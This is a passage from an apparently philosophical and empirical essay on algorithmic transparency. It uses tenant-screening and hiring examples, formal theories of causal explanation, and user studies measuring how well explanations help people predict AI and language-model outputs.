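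Olga knows only that a reference would have made the difference in her own case, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Counting her own rejection, she has 2 correct answers, fewer than Ruth, who knows nothing about the rule. Yet Olga will get a flat and Ruth will probably give up. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones seems fairer, since it would give Olga 2 and Ruth 0, but Tom and Nadia would still tie at 4.

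These scores also measure only what people already grasp, so they leave out what people are in a position to grasp. If the agency publishes the rule and anyone could read it in a minute, a test of transparency would have to score each person on what she could answer after reading it.

A larger program with thirty yes-or-no conditions would have more than a billion possible profiles, so a tester would have to choose a sample to ask about. Experimenters do the same when they ask people to predict a model's price estimates for apartments.

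### Allowing for guesses

AI researchers use a similar measure called simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In the counterfactual version, the predictor sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.

Ruth's 4 out of 8 shows why a raw score is not enough, since anyone could get it without knowing anything. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare the accuracy of predictions made with an explanation to the accuracy of predictions made without one:

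gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled. If we take Ruth's 50% as the accuracy without an explanation, Tom and Nadia each have a gain of 0.5 and Piet has a gain of 1.

Mayne and colleagues used this measure on 18 language models, which answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted how the 18 would answer 7,000 related questions. The explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in these predictions. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

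The researchers say that the validity of any such test depends on how the related questions are chosen. A question that differs too much from the original tests the wrong thing. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mainly tests the model on dollar bills. So the researchers took their questions from real datasets and let each differ from the original in no more than two features. This limit is sensible, but it would not separate Tom from Nadia, because each of them is wrong about one of the three profiles that differ from their own in one condition and one of the three that differ in two.

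The score also depends on who makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models of varying ability. The explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models standing in for readers can bypass the explanation. A model that already has a good idea of what letting agencies want might predict most decisions without using the explanation, so its score would be weak evidence of how well a tenant could predict them. This dependence on the predictor fits a definition that makes transparency relative to a person.

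### A ranking with gaps

We can compare people without deciding how much each question matters if we say that one person grasps at least as much as another when she correctly answers every question that the other does. Piet then ranks above everyone else. Nadia ranks above Olga because she is right about both profiles Olga knows about and about others too. But neither Tom nor Nadia ranks above the other, since each is right about some profiles that the other gets wrong.

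Tom doesn't rank above Ruth either, because Ruth correctly expects the program to reject someone who has only a clean record, and Tom gets this wrong. We may want to ignore Ruth's correct answers because she has no good reason for them. That would put her at the bottom but still leave Tom and Nadia unranked relative to each other. The result is a partial ranking, in which some pairs have no order.

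To get a full ranking, we have to give each question a weight and add up the weights of the correct answers. Suppose the question about someone with a sufficient income and a reference counts three times as much as any other, because these applicants could get a reference soonest. The maximum is then 10, and Nadia scores 8 to Tom's 6. Now suppose instead that the arrears are a clerical error that the agency could correct in a day, and that the only landlord who could write a reference has died. Then the question about income and a clean record should get the extra weight, and Tom scores 8 to Nadia's 6.

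De Jong and De Haro reach a similar view about technology in general. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not well enough to repair it. They match designing a device with what-if questions about its structure, operating it with questions about its performance, and devising new uses for it with questions about whether it is appropriate for an aim. They expect the threshold for sufficient understanding to vary with a person's role and goals.

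It seems best to treat degrees of grasp as fully ranked only for a given purpose, and as partly ranked otherwise. Which purposes should count is a question about relevant explanations, and it matters a great deal for job applicants. The phrase "to the extent that" in Vaassen's definition doesn't require a full ranking. We can still say that the program becomes more transparent to Tom when he learns the rule, because he can then answer every question he could answer before, and two more. But calling a program "75% transparent" means very little unless we know which questions the number was based on.

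### Explanations for someone who already knows something

So far we have been scoring people, but formal theories of explanation usually score explanations, given what a person already believes. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) starts from an example by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not the dangers of asbestos needs to hear about the dangers, while someone who knows the dangers but not his job needs to hear about the job.

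They describe the world with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for how some depend on others. A "context" fixes the values that come from outside the model, such as whether an applicant has a reference. The person's beliefs are represented by K, the set of contexts she considers possible. If she knows the causal model, then a fact X = x explains an outcome φ relative to K under four conditions:

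- EX1: φ holds in every context in K, so she takes the outcome as established.
- EX2: in every context in K where X = x holds, it is a sufficient cause of φ.
- EX3: X = x is minimal, so no part of it would satisfy EX2 alone.
- EX4: X = x holds in some contexts in K and fails in others, so she considers it possible but doesn't already know it.

Roughly, X = x is a "sufficient cause" of φ if both are true and φ would have been false had X been different. When testing this, we may also change some other variables, within limits. This matters when an outcome has more causes than it needs. For example, if two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest, each match still counts as a cause.

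Suppose a friend of the applicant knows the rule and hears about the rejection, but knows nothing about her file. As far as he knows, she could have any of the four profiles that the program rejects. "She has arrears" then satisfies all four conditions for an explanation. It is true in three of the profiles, and in each of them it is a cause of the rejection. One of the three is the profile that meets none of the rule's requirements. In that profile, a clean record alone would not have prevented the rejection, but a clean record and a sufficient income together would have. By the same reasoning, the lack of a reference and an insufficient income are each explanations too.

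If the friend also knows that her income is sufficient, only one profile remains. He can work out that she has arrears and no reference, so EX4 fails and nothing is left to explain. Halpern and Pearl accept this result because, on their view, he already knows why she was rejected. So we can't measure transparency by counting the explanations still available to someone, since the friend has none left because he already understands the rejection.

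The applicant, by contrast, knows her file but not the rule. For such cases, Halpern and Pearl offer a more general definition in which K contains pairs of a causal model and a context, and an explanation consists of some causal information and a fact. But EX4 still applies to the fact. On a strict reading, the agency therefore can't explain the rejection to her by telling her the rule, because she already knows about her arrears and missing reference. This is hard to reconcile with the example of Mr. Johansson, where learning about asbestos was enough. The definition fits better if she had forgotten an old unpaid bill, because she would then learn about both the rule and the arrears.

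### Partial explanations and explanatory power

Some explanations almost meet the conditions. If Victoria comes home with a tan, "she went to the Canary Islands" is a good explanation, but it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. Let K* be the largest part of K relative to which X = x is an explanation. Halpern and Pearl define the goodness of a partial explanation as

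Pr(K* | X = x).

The goodness of a partial explanation is the probability that the explanation works, given that the stated fact is true. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given that Victoria went on a trip and came back with a tan, her trip is a partial explanation of the tan with a goodness of 0.9.

Goodness alone is not enough. If someone considers it just possible that a forest fire burned in some other gas, "there was oxygen" is a very good partial explanation of the fire by this standard, although it tells her almost nothing. "You applied" fails in much the same way as an explanation of a rejection. So they also define explanatory power as

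Pr⁻(K* | X = x),

where Pr⁻ stands for the person's probabilities before she learned of the outcome. Oxygen has very little power because there is nearly always oxygen and rarely a fire. Gärdenfors had used Pr⁻(φ | X = x), which measures how strongly the fact would have led her to expect the outcome. But this gives a falling barometer great power to explain rain. On the revised formula its power is zero, since the barometer never causes the rain.

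In the tenant's case, suppose the friend first considers all eight profiles equally likely. The program rejects half of them, but three of the four with arrears. So the explanatory power of "she has arrears" is 3/4. This explanation is still rather weak, because many people with arrears get a flat.

*Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) uses a revised definition that deals with this weakness. An explanation must now be enough to produce the outcome in every setting the person considers possible, even settings where the outcome didn't occur. If the person considers all eight profiles possible, arrears alone no longer qualify, because someone with arrears, a sufficient income and a reference gets accepted. "She has arrears and no reference" does qualify. Arrears alone are still a partial explanation, since giving every applicant arrears would lead to rejection in six of the eight profiles.

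Halpern also prefers explanations that are more likely to be true given the outcome. Here that favours the weaker explanation, because three of the four profiles that the program rejects have arrears, but only two have both arrears and no reference. The fuller explanation, however, guarantees the rejection. Halpern and Pearl had already noticed this tension between power and probability and found no obvious way to resolve it. So two explanations, like two people, may have no clear ranking, even for a single listener.

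### Choosing which cause to mention

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, add a speaker. The listener has beliefs about how the world may work and a decision to make. The speaker knows the truth and chooses a statement of the form "because X = x" to help him decide well. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the result of his decision:

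goodness = (expected reward after hearing the explanation) − (expected reward without it).

The rewards are those he would receive in the actual situation, which the speaker knows.

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. The listener knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either or both of them caused the fire. He also has a thatched roof and is deciding whether to replace it. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of the four possibilities he considers, so they are equally informative, but only the thatch bears on his decision. With the example's payoffs, though, a perfectly rational listener would replace his roof whatever he heard. The thatch explanation is more useful only because, in the model, he can choose the worse option by mistake.

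In the tenant's case, the difference can matter to a perfectly rational listener as well. Suppose the applicant considers four rules equally likely for people with a sufficient income: they need a clean record, a reference, either, or both. In fact, either is enough. Getting a reference will leave her 2 units better off if it gets her the flat and 3 units worse off if it doesn't. With no explanation, her expected reward from getting a reference is −0.5, so she doesn't get one.

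If the agency tells her "because you had no reference", she can rule out that only the record counts. The expected reward rises to 1/3, so she gets the letter and ends up 2 units better off. If it tells her "because you had arrears", she can rule out that only the reference counts. The expected reward falls to −4/3, so she stays at home. Both statements are true and each rules out one possibility, but the first has a goodness of 2 and the second 0.

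The theory also covers what listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. He already knows that Charlie is cross about the lateness. When a friend tells him "because you were late", he can still learn that the birthday isn't the problem. This contradicts EX4, because Bob already knew about the cause he was given. Harding and colleagues reject that condition. They also reject EX2. The applicant's case supports them, because she doesn't yet know which facts in her file are causes, and "you had no reference" would help her.

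Inferences of this kind depend on the speaker being helpful and well informed, as the theory assumes. If the agency sends everyone with arrears a standard letter that mentions only the arrears, the explanation is true, but an applicant who trusts the agency to be helpful may wrongly conclude from it that a reference would have made no difference.

Often a speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces. Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game" for these cases. The listener picks one variable, and his reward is the probability that changing it would change the outcome in a randomly chosen context. Suppose that 90% of applicants have a sufficient income, 80% have a clean record and 30% have a reference, all independently. Changing the record changes the decision when exactly one of the other two conditions holds, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The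 probability is 0.62 for income and 0.26 for a reference.

So a speaker guided by this game would prefer to mention the arrears, the one thing our applicant can't change for six years. The game deliberately ignores the actual context, which makes it a reasonable guide for someone writing a leaflet for all applicants but a poor one for an agency that has the applicant's file.

### What guarantees a rejection and what would have prevented it

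*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of explanation that can guide action. A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee the outcome. For the applicant, having arrears and no reference guarantees rejection, whatever her income. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different outcome. A reference would have got her the flat, provided her income and record stayed the same.

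She learns from the sufficient explanation that a pay rise won't help, and from the counterfactual explanation what will. She could work out both from the rule, but neither explanation alone would give her the rule.

Beckers places actual causes between the two. An applicant who meets none of the three conditions would still have been rejected if he had only added a reference, so the missing reference isn't a counterfactual explanation of his rejection. But having arrears and no reference was enough to guarantee the rejection, and having arrears with a reference would not have been, so the missing reference is an actual cause. This seems right, because he needs to fix two things and a reference could be one of them.

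Things get more complicated when the inputs affect one another. In Beckers's main example, a bank approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings − 225,000 > 0,

and an applicant's savings equal 30% of her income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 falls short. If her savings stayed the same, she would need an income of just over 100,000. But a higher income would also raise her savings, so just over 85,000 would be enough. An applicant who hears the lower figure might decide that she can spend some of her savings, and the bank would then reject her again. Beckers concludes that a good explanation should also specify which factors must keep their present values and which must be left to develop as usual.

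The tenant could make a similar mistake. Suppose the agency counts savings when it decides whether an income is sufficient, and her old landlord will write a reference only if she first pays what she owes. If the payment leaves her below the income requirement, she will come back with only the reference and score 1. A reference would have changed the decision if her income had stayed the same, but she couldn't get one without lowering what the agency counts as her income.

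Many methods for explaining AI decisions assume that the inputs don't affect one another. Beckers proves that several different kinds of sufficiency become equivalent under this assumption, and so do several kinds of counterfactual dependence. Applicants often can't change one thing about their situation without changing others, as we can in a table of eight profiles, so someone could answer all eight what-if questions correctly and still draw bad advice from her answers.

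### Factors missing from the list

All these methods start from a list of variables. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of the causal model. Harding and colleagues assume that all the possibilities the listener considers involve the same variables. They acknowledge, however, that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never thought of. For example, a tenant who doesn't know that landlords' references exist can't consider the possibility that she needs one.

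Halpern and Pearl show how much can depend on the list of variables in a model. In their example, a television has sound but no picture. The viewer knows that a faulty picture tube could cause this, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for unknown reasons. If the model treats these reasons as background, the missing picture may have no full explanation. Adding a variable for them provides one, even though nobody has learned anything about televisions. Halpern and Pearl compare adding such a variable to introducing gods to explain otherwise inexplicable events.

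The four applicants' scores are just as sensitive. Suppose the program also subtracts 1 point from anyone whose last address was outside the city, and nobody knows this. There are now sixteen profiles. Nothing changes for people from the city, but people from outside need both a sufficient income and a clean record, and a reference makes no difference to their outcome.

With one extra variable, Piet, who seemed to know the whole rule, gets 14 out of 16. Tom, who had been tied with Nadia, gets 12. Nadia falls to 10, the same as Ruth, who still expects the program to reject everyone. If the applicants come from outside the city, Nadia's letter won't get her the flat either.

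The original eight questions would never have revealed this, because none of them involves an address. Piet would get full marks every time and discover his mistake only when the program rejected someone he expected it to accept.

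## An apartment-price model shown to thousands of people

Piet, Nadia and the other tenants are invented, but researchers have given real people much the same test. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people worked with a model that estimates apartment prices. Some of them could see how the model worked. If seeing more of the causes of an outcome helps people grasp it, this group should have been better than the others at guessing the model's estimates.

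The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One version of the model used only two of these facts:

estimate = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet therefore comes to $1.58 million. The other version kept the same three numbers and added terms for the remaining six facts. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two versions' estimates were the same for the ordinary apartments in the experiment.

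The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Four groups of about 250 each were given either the two-factor or the eight-factor model, with its formula shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The participants practised on ten apartments, then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then said what they thought the apartment had sold for. A second experiment, with 750 people, repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were almost the same.

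### Two factors and eight

People who saw the two-factor formula guessed the model's estimates much more accurately than the other groups. People who saw the eight-factor formula were the least accurate, although they could have used it to calculate the exact estimates.

The researchers noticed this second result only after the fact, and they compared the group that saw the eight-factor formula with the other three groups combined, two of which had a simpler model to guess. The fairer comparison is with people who had the same model but did not see its formula. The published statistics imply that seeing the formula made guesses worse by about 2.0 standard errors in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second. This difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small next to the benefit of seeing the two-factor formula, which was about 7 standard errors in each experiment.

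Some evidence also suggests that people learned the short formula instead of just reading it off the screen. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's estimate. Those who had seen the two-factor formula for earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's than other participants did. They had apparently remembered what a bathroom and a square foot were worth and applied this to new apartments, much as the man with the radio can predict what a quarter-turn of the knob will do.

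### Following the model and catching its mistakes

The researchers expected people to follow a simple, visible formula more closely than a complicated, hidden one, but found no significant difference. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's estimates, which were more accurate than their own. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning about the model and then revised their estimates. The researchers found no significant difference in how far people moved towards the model's estimates, whether the formula was short and visible or long and hidden. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

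Each test ended with unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-factor model values that apartment at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whether or not anyone would use it. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated estimate than people who couldn't. In the third experiment the difference disappeared, perhaps because people had already looked at the apartment and estimated its price themselves.

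The researchers suspected that information overload had kept people who saw the formula from noticing the strange layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-factor model. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than people who didn't.

This fits the overload explanation, but the message would help anyone who had missed the third bathroom, whether or not overload was the cause. The formula in that experiment also contained only three numbers. If the amount of information were the problem, people should have been much worse at catching mistakes with the eight-factor formula than with the two-factor one, but the researchers saw no strong effect of that kind. People may have adopted the model's way of pricing an apartment.

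Catching a model's mistakes is a poor test of whether someone grasps its outcomes. People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for an odd layout, so they predicted a lower estimate than it gave. The researchers think that having this low number in mind, though it was wrong about the model, may have helped them give a more realistic price. A participant who knew why the model estimated $1.5 million could still believe it if she knew little about apartments. The researchers, who knew more, could see that the formula overvalued bathrooms, so they used it to design the odd apartments.

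### Predicting an outcome without knowing its causes

Guessing the model's estimates, a test of simulatability, matches Vaassen's account of grasp much more closely. The model applies the same formula to every apartment, so each new apartment is in effect a what-if question, such as what the estimate for an earlier apartment would have been if that apartment had been larger. But grasp also requires knowing what caused the outcome, and people can often predict an outcome from something that didn't cause it.

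The ten ordinary test apartments show how easily this can happen. The two-factor model doesn't use the number of bedrooms, yet its predictions rose with it, from $630,000 for the one studio to an average of about $756,000 for the one-bedroom apartments, $1.42 million for the two-bedroom apartments and $1.97 million for the one three-bedroom apartment. A participant who expected these figures based only on the number of bedrooms would be off by about $136,000 on average, which isn't bad for someone who is wrong about what the model uses. Like the barometer, the number of bedrooms goes with the outcome, but changing it would not change the outcome. The apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms would expose her mistake, because she would expect about $756,000, half of what the model predicts.

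A low average error, like Tom's score on the tenant-screening rule, can hide ignorance about the one thing a person needs to know. Suppose an owner wants to turn her second bedroom into a second bathroom. The two-factor model would raise its estimate by $350,000 and take nothing off for the lost bedroom. She could guess most of the model's estimates fairly well from floor area and still get this change wrong. Nobody in the experiments had to predict it.

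Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested both parts of grasp. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A line belonged to class A if it contained a certain peak and to class B if it contained a certain dip, but every line also had random peaks and dips of similar size. Coloured highlighting, of the kind many explanation methods produce, marked the part of the line that determined its class. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

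With perfectly placed highlighting, participants were right 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They split into people who predicted very well and people who did hardly better than chance. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people in this group mentioned peaks or dips, while 31 named something else, such as the general trend of the line, and 6 named no pattern. Some participants predicted well and still described the wrong pattern. They may have learned something they couldn't put into words, or they may have used a substitute for the real cause, like the person who counts bedrooms. This is roughly the reverse of the insulin experiment, where people could name the factor that mattered but couldn't predict the advice.

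In the other groups, the researchers moved the highlighting so that it only partly covered the right spot. Accuracy was 62.5% with an overlap of 85%, 54.4% with 70%, and 52.5% with 55%. The drop at 85% was too uncertain to count as a real difference. In that group, 17 of the 51 people named the right pattern, slightly more than in the group with perfect highlighting.

An explanation can also let people predict an AI's output without understanding how the AI reached it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict how an AI would classify wines, forests or people's incomes from five attributes. One group saw no explanations. A second saw how important each attribute was to the decision, and a third also saw which class each attribute counted towards. People in the third group mostly added up the coloured bars in the explanation and picked the class with the larger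 total, which they could do without knowing how alcohol or acidity affects the way the AI classifies a wine.

The researchers therefore also tested people without the explanations. Those who had practised with either kind of explanation generally still did better than those who had never seen one, so they had learned something about how the AI decides. But of those who had practised with the fullest explanations, only about a third to two thirds, depending on the dataset, seemed to keep weighing all the attributes in this way. The rest relied on only a few. The results also cover only people who could read the display, because another 165 failed a comprehension check and did not take part.

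### When a language model explains itself

A language model can explain its answer in fluent sentences, which many people will find easier to follow than a formula or a chart. Whether the explanation is true is a separate question from whether it helps anyone predict what the model will say next. To measure how much it helps, researchers again compare predictions made with and without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor makes both, first without the explanation and then with it.

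Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well 28 people could predict the answers of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They changed each of 50 yes-or-no questions in seven ways. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Participants correctly predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question 61.4% of the time without its explanation of its original answer and 63.4% of the time with it, a gain of 14 correct answers in 700.

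The gain depended on how the question had changed, and was largest, at 6 percentage points, when the new question included extra background facts. When the new question reversed an assumption behind the old one, people were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than chance. The participants' notes help explain why. An explanation was useful when it stated a general criterion that also applied to the new question, and much less useful when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes an explanation misled people who had been right. One participant read that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than certain other jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. This is close to Buijsman's complaint about counterfactuals without a generalization, because in both cases the person given the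 explanation has to supply the rule.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and the explanations helped them far more than they helped people. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. These figures may not be strictly comparable, since the researchers also tracked how often the models were willing to guess. But on the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. That is a good reason to be careful with the many recent studies that use language models in place of people, which also disagree with one another. In *Would this change your answer?*, which dealt with mistakes and unusual behaviour, ordinary models' explanations did not help any of the five predictors.

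### Feeling that one understands

The explanations barely improved people's predictions of GPT-4, but they raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Psychologists have studied this kind of overconfidence since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated themselves less on facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta.

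These people may not have overrated their grasp in Vaassen's sense. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who say they know how a device works may be thinking of how to use it. Someone who can work a zipper and knows what will happen if she pulls the tab meets the standard of the volume knob, even if she can't describe the teeth. The ratings may also have fallen because trying to explain anything makes people more modest about their knowledge in general, rather than because they discovered particular gaps. In three experiments, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that trying to explain a zipper also made people say they knew less about how snow forms.

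Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to explain how an AI reached its predictions, but also tested whether they could predict its outcomes, which comes closer to grasp in Vaassen's sense. Their AI estimated the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. An explanation method called SHAP divided each estimate among facts about the borrower, showing, for instance, that having three or more dependents had lowered one person's risk by 7 percentage points. In the online version of the study, 107 people rated their own understanding five times on a seven-point scale:

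| Stage | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates alone | 4.33 |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing how the AI works | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 |

They answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, when guessing would give 1.86. Their confidence changed little when they described the AI or took the test. When they learned their scores, it fell below its level before they had seen any explanations. Another 40 people did the study with a researcher watching by video. They spent longer on it and lowered their ratings as soon as they had to write an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had, but they answered only slightly more questions correctly. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanations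 improved people's grasp of the AI. Most people did overestimate how well they grasped it.

Where an explanation comes from may also matter. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain four topics and later wrote their explanations. Students who got their information by asking a chatbot overrated themselves the most. They also wrote less accurate explanations than students who had read the same texts directly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up. That feeling is partly right about what they are in a position to grasp, but they can't use the information to predict anything until they have looked it up and understood it.

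People can also underrate their own understanding. *Better Together?* (2024) describes earlier research in which dense explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but lowered their own ratings of it. The suggested reason is that people judge how much they understand relative to how much information they are given. A long explanation makes them aware of how much they have not taken in, while someone who sees no explanation has nothing to be confused by. Asking people whether a system is transparent to them is therefore unreliable, because they may overrate or underrate their understanding.

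### Whether more causes can mean less grasp

The apartment experiments give some support to Vaassen's remark that an explanation can contain so many causes that it confuses people. People who saw all eight terms of the formula predicted the model's prices slightly worse than people who saw none. But they had to predict a total price, and every extra factor adds a step to that calculation. Nobody asked them what one more bathroom would add. They could have read the answer, $350,000, off the screen, and checked just as easily whether the distance to the subway counted, while people without the formula could only have guessed. On questions about a single change, which are often the ones an owner or an applicant cares about, the long formula might well have given people more grasp.

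The participants were also working quickly through a dozen apartments for a flat $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. Anyone with a calculator and a few minutes could have worked out the eight-factor estimate exactly. By Vaassen's definition, the model was arguably quite transparent to these people, because they were in a position to grasp its outcomes even if most of them didn't. The experiments measured how much people grasped with the effort they chose to make. By contrast, no amount of effort would let an applicant use a printout of several billion weights.

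We also don't know how many factors make an explanation too long. The apartment experiments tested no number between two and eight, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed all their human participants five attributes. They varied the number from one to nine only with simulated participants, modelled on the behaviour of the real ones. As the number of attributes grew, the simulated participants predicted less accurately without explanations, but more accurately with explanations that showed which way each attribute counted. The simulated participants keep adding up the bars however many there are, which real people may not do, and the researchers offer the result only as a hypothesis to test. If it holds, overload depends on how an explanation presents the causes as well as on how many it includes.

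The apartment experiments also changed the model along with the explanation. People who saw the short formula had only two causes to learn, so their success doesn't show that a short explanation of a complicated model would work as well. To test that, researchers would have to give people the eight-factor model and explain only how bathrooms and floor area affect its estimates, a combination none of the 3,800 participants saw.

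## A hiring algorithm and the explanations an applicant needs

Anyone who explains only part of a complicated model has to choose which causes to leave out. Vaassen suggests basing this choice on what people need to know to plan their lives, and illustrates this with an imaginary algorithm, GOV-1, that selects candidates for every government job.

Applicants fill out a questionnaire, and GOV-1 uses their answers to pick a candidate. Careful analysis has shown that no human panel, other algorithm or combination of the two would find better candidates. GOV-1 isn't biased, and people trust it. Rejected applicants can demand reconsideration by a system without AI, and the government is accountable for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers.

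Suppose a student wants to work for the government after she graduates. She has given up her role in the student union to take an extra maths course, which may have been a mistake. An exchange year abroad may matter more than high grades. GOV-1 may even give weight to something that seems unrelated to the job, since AI systems can pick up patterns that people don't notice. The student also has other goals, such as starting a family, keeping up with her friends and learning the sitar. She can't sensibly weigh them against a government career if she doesn't know what that career would require.

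### From hidden causes to lost autonomy

Vaassen's argument that this is a moral problem has four premises:

1. People who can't grasp the causal explanations of a system's outcomes don't know how to affect or predict those outcomes.
2. People shape their lives partly by preparing for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a college place or affordable insurance.
3. If they can't find out what counts in these decisions, they are less able to pursue their goals through deliberate action, which is what Vaassen means by autonomy.
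4. Autonomy matters morally.

If the premises are true, there is a moral reason to object to opacity in life-changing decisions, even when the system is reliable, fair and open to appeal.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of opacity, because grasping an outcome includes understanding how it would change if its causes changed. Developers could make GOV-1 fairer or more accurate while leaving it completely opaque, but they could not tell applicants how to affect its decisions without making it more transparent. Vaassen thinks writers on explainable AI have mostly overlooked this. A 2021 survey of more than 100 texts listed 28 things people want from explainable AI, and none of them was helping affected people influence outcomes.

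Explanations can support people's autonomy by helping them predict outcomes they can't change. If GOV-1 accepted only people born in the capital, a student born elsewhere could do nothing to qualify, but knowing this would let her stop preparing for a job she will never get.

The third premise is more controversial, because philosophers disagree about what autonomy is. John Christman holds that people can be autonomous even if they act on false beliefs, as long as the beliefs are rational. A student who reasonably but wrongly thinks that political science will help her more than physics might then be fully autonomous. Christman makes an exception for people who got their beliefs from a manipulator and would not accept being influenced that way. Vaassen thinks this suggests that even Christman would have to take GOV-1 seriously, but nobody is manipulating the student. A more persuasive point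 is that many philosophers connect autonomy with long-term control over one's life, which is hard to have without information.

However, ignorance alone may not undermine autonomy. Nobody knows which skills employers will want in twenty years, and we don't usually say that this makes us less autonomous. GOV-1 is different because the government chose to use it and could do more to find out how it works.

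Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for outcomes they don't know how to bring about or avoid. If the student works hard at the wrong things, it seems unfair to blame her for not getting the job. The right of appeal might help her, though, because she can prepare for the appeals system instead if it can appoint her and publishes its criteria. The case is strongest if we assume appeals are just as hard to prepare for.

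### Dependences that are robust and usable

The argument also suggests which explanations are relevant. Vaassen thinks that applicants need to know which changes in their answers robustly go with changes in GOV-1's decisions, and that the explanations must fit their needs and perspective.

Suppose the government tells an applicant that her answers activated node 64879508, which activated node 0540324875 but inhibited node 45009783245, and that this pattern leads to rejection. This may be a correct causal explanation, but she can't use it unless she knows what the nodes do.

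A dependence can also be too fragile to matter. For example, a Twitter handle without numerals might raise a white woman's chances of getting a job by 0.02% if she has a law degree from a foreign university, and make no difference to anyone else. If that means 0.02 percentage points, about 5,000 of these women would have to remove the numerals from their handles for one more of them to get a job.

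By contrast, nearly everyone would want to know that GOV-1 requires a university degree. In Vaassen's example, applicants without one can get a job only if they score above 150 on an IQ test and show that they are very unwilling to believe conspiracy theories. About one person in 2,300 scores that high on the usual scale, so most school-leavers can ignore the exception.

The last example is a human committee with an implicit racial bias. Its members may sincerely explain their decisions by their beliefs and goals, such as wanting someone with more experience, but still systematically mark down people with foreign-sounding names. Their decisions depend robustly on names even though none of them believes names matter. An applicant who knew this could apply elsewhere or use another name, though she shouldn't have to. Vaassen concludes that no single level of description is always the right one.

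Vaassen looks for dependences that hold across the situations in which people will use the system. This seems right for a leaflet for all applicants, but not always for an explanation to one person. The Twitter example involves a tiny effect on a tiny group, and knowing about it is useless to the women in that group only because the effect is tiny. Suppose a short accounting course would raise the same women's chances by 40 percentage points and do nothing for anyone else. Few applicants would need to know this, but a white woman with a foreign law degree would want to know it more than almost anything else about GOV-1. For her, a dependence only has to hold across the circumstances she is likely to be in.

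### How philosophers of causation choose between explanations

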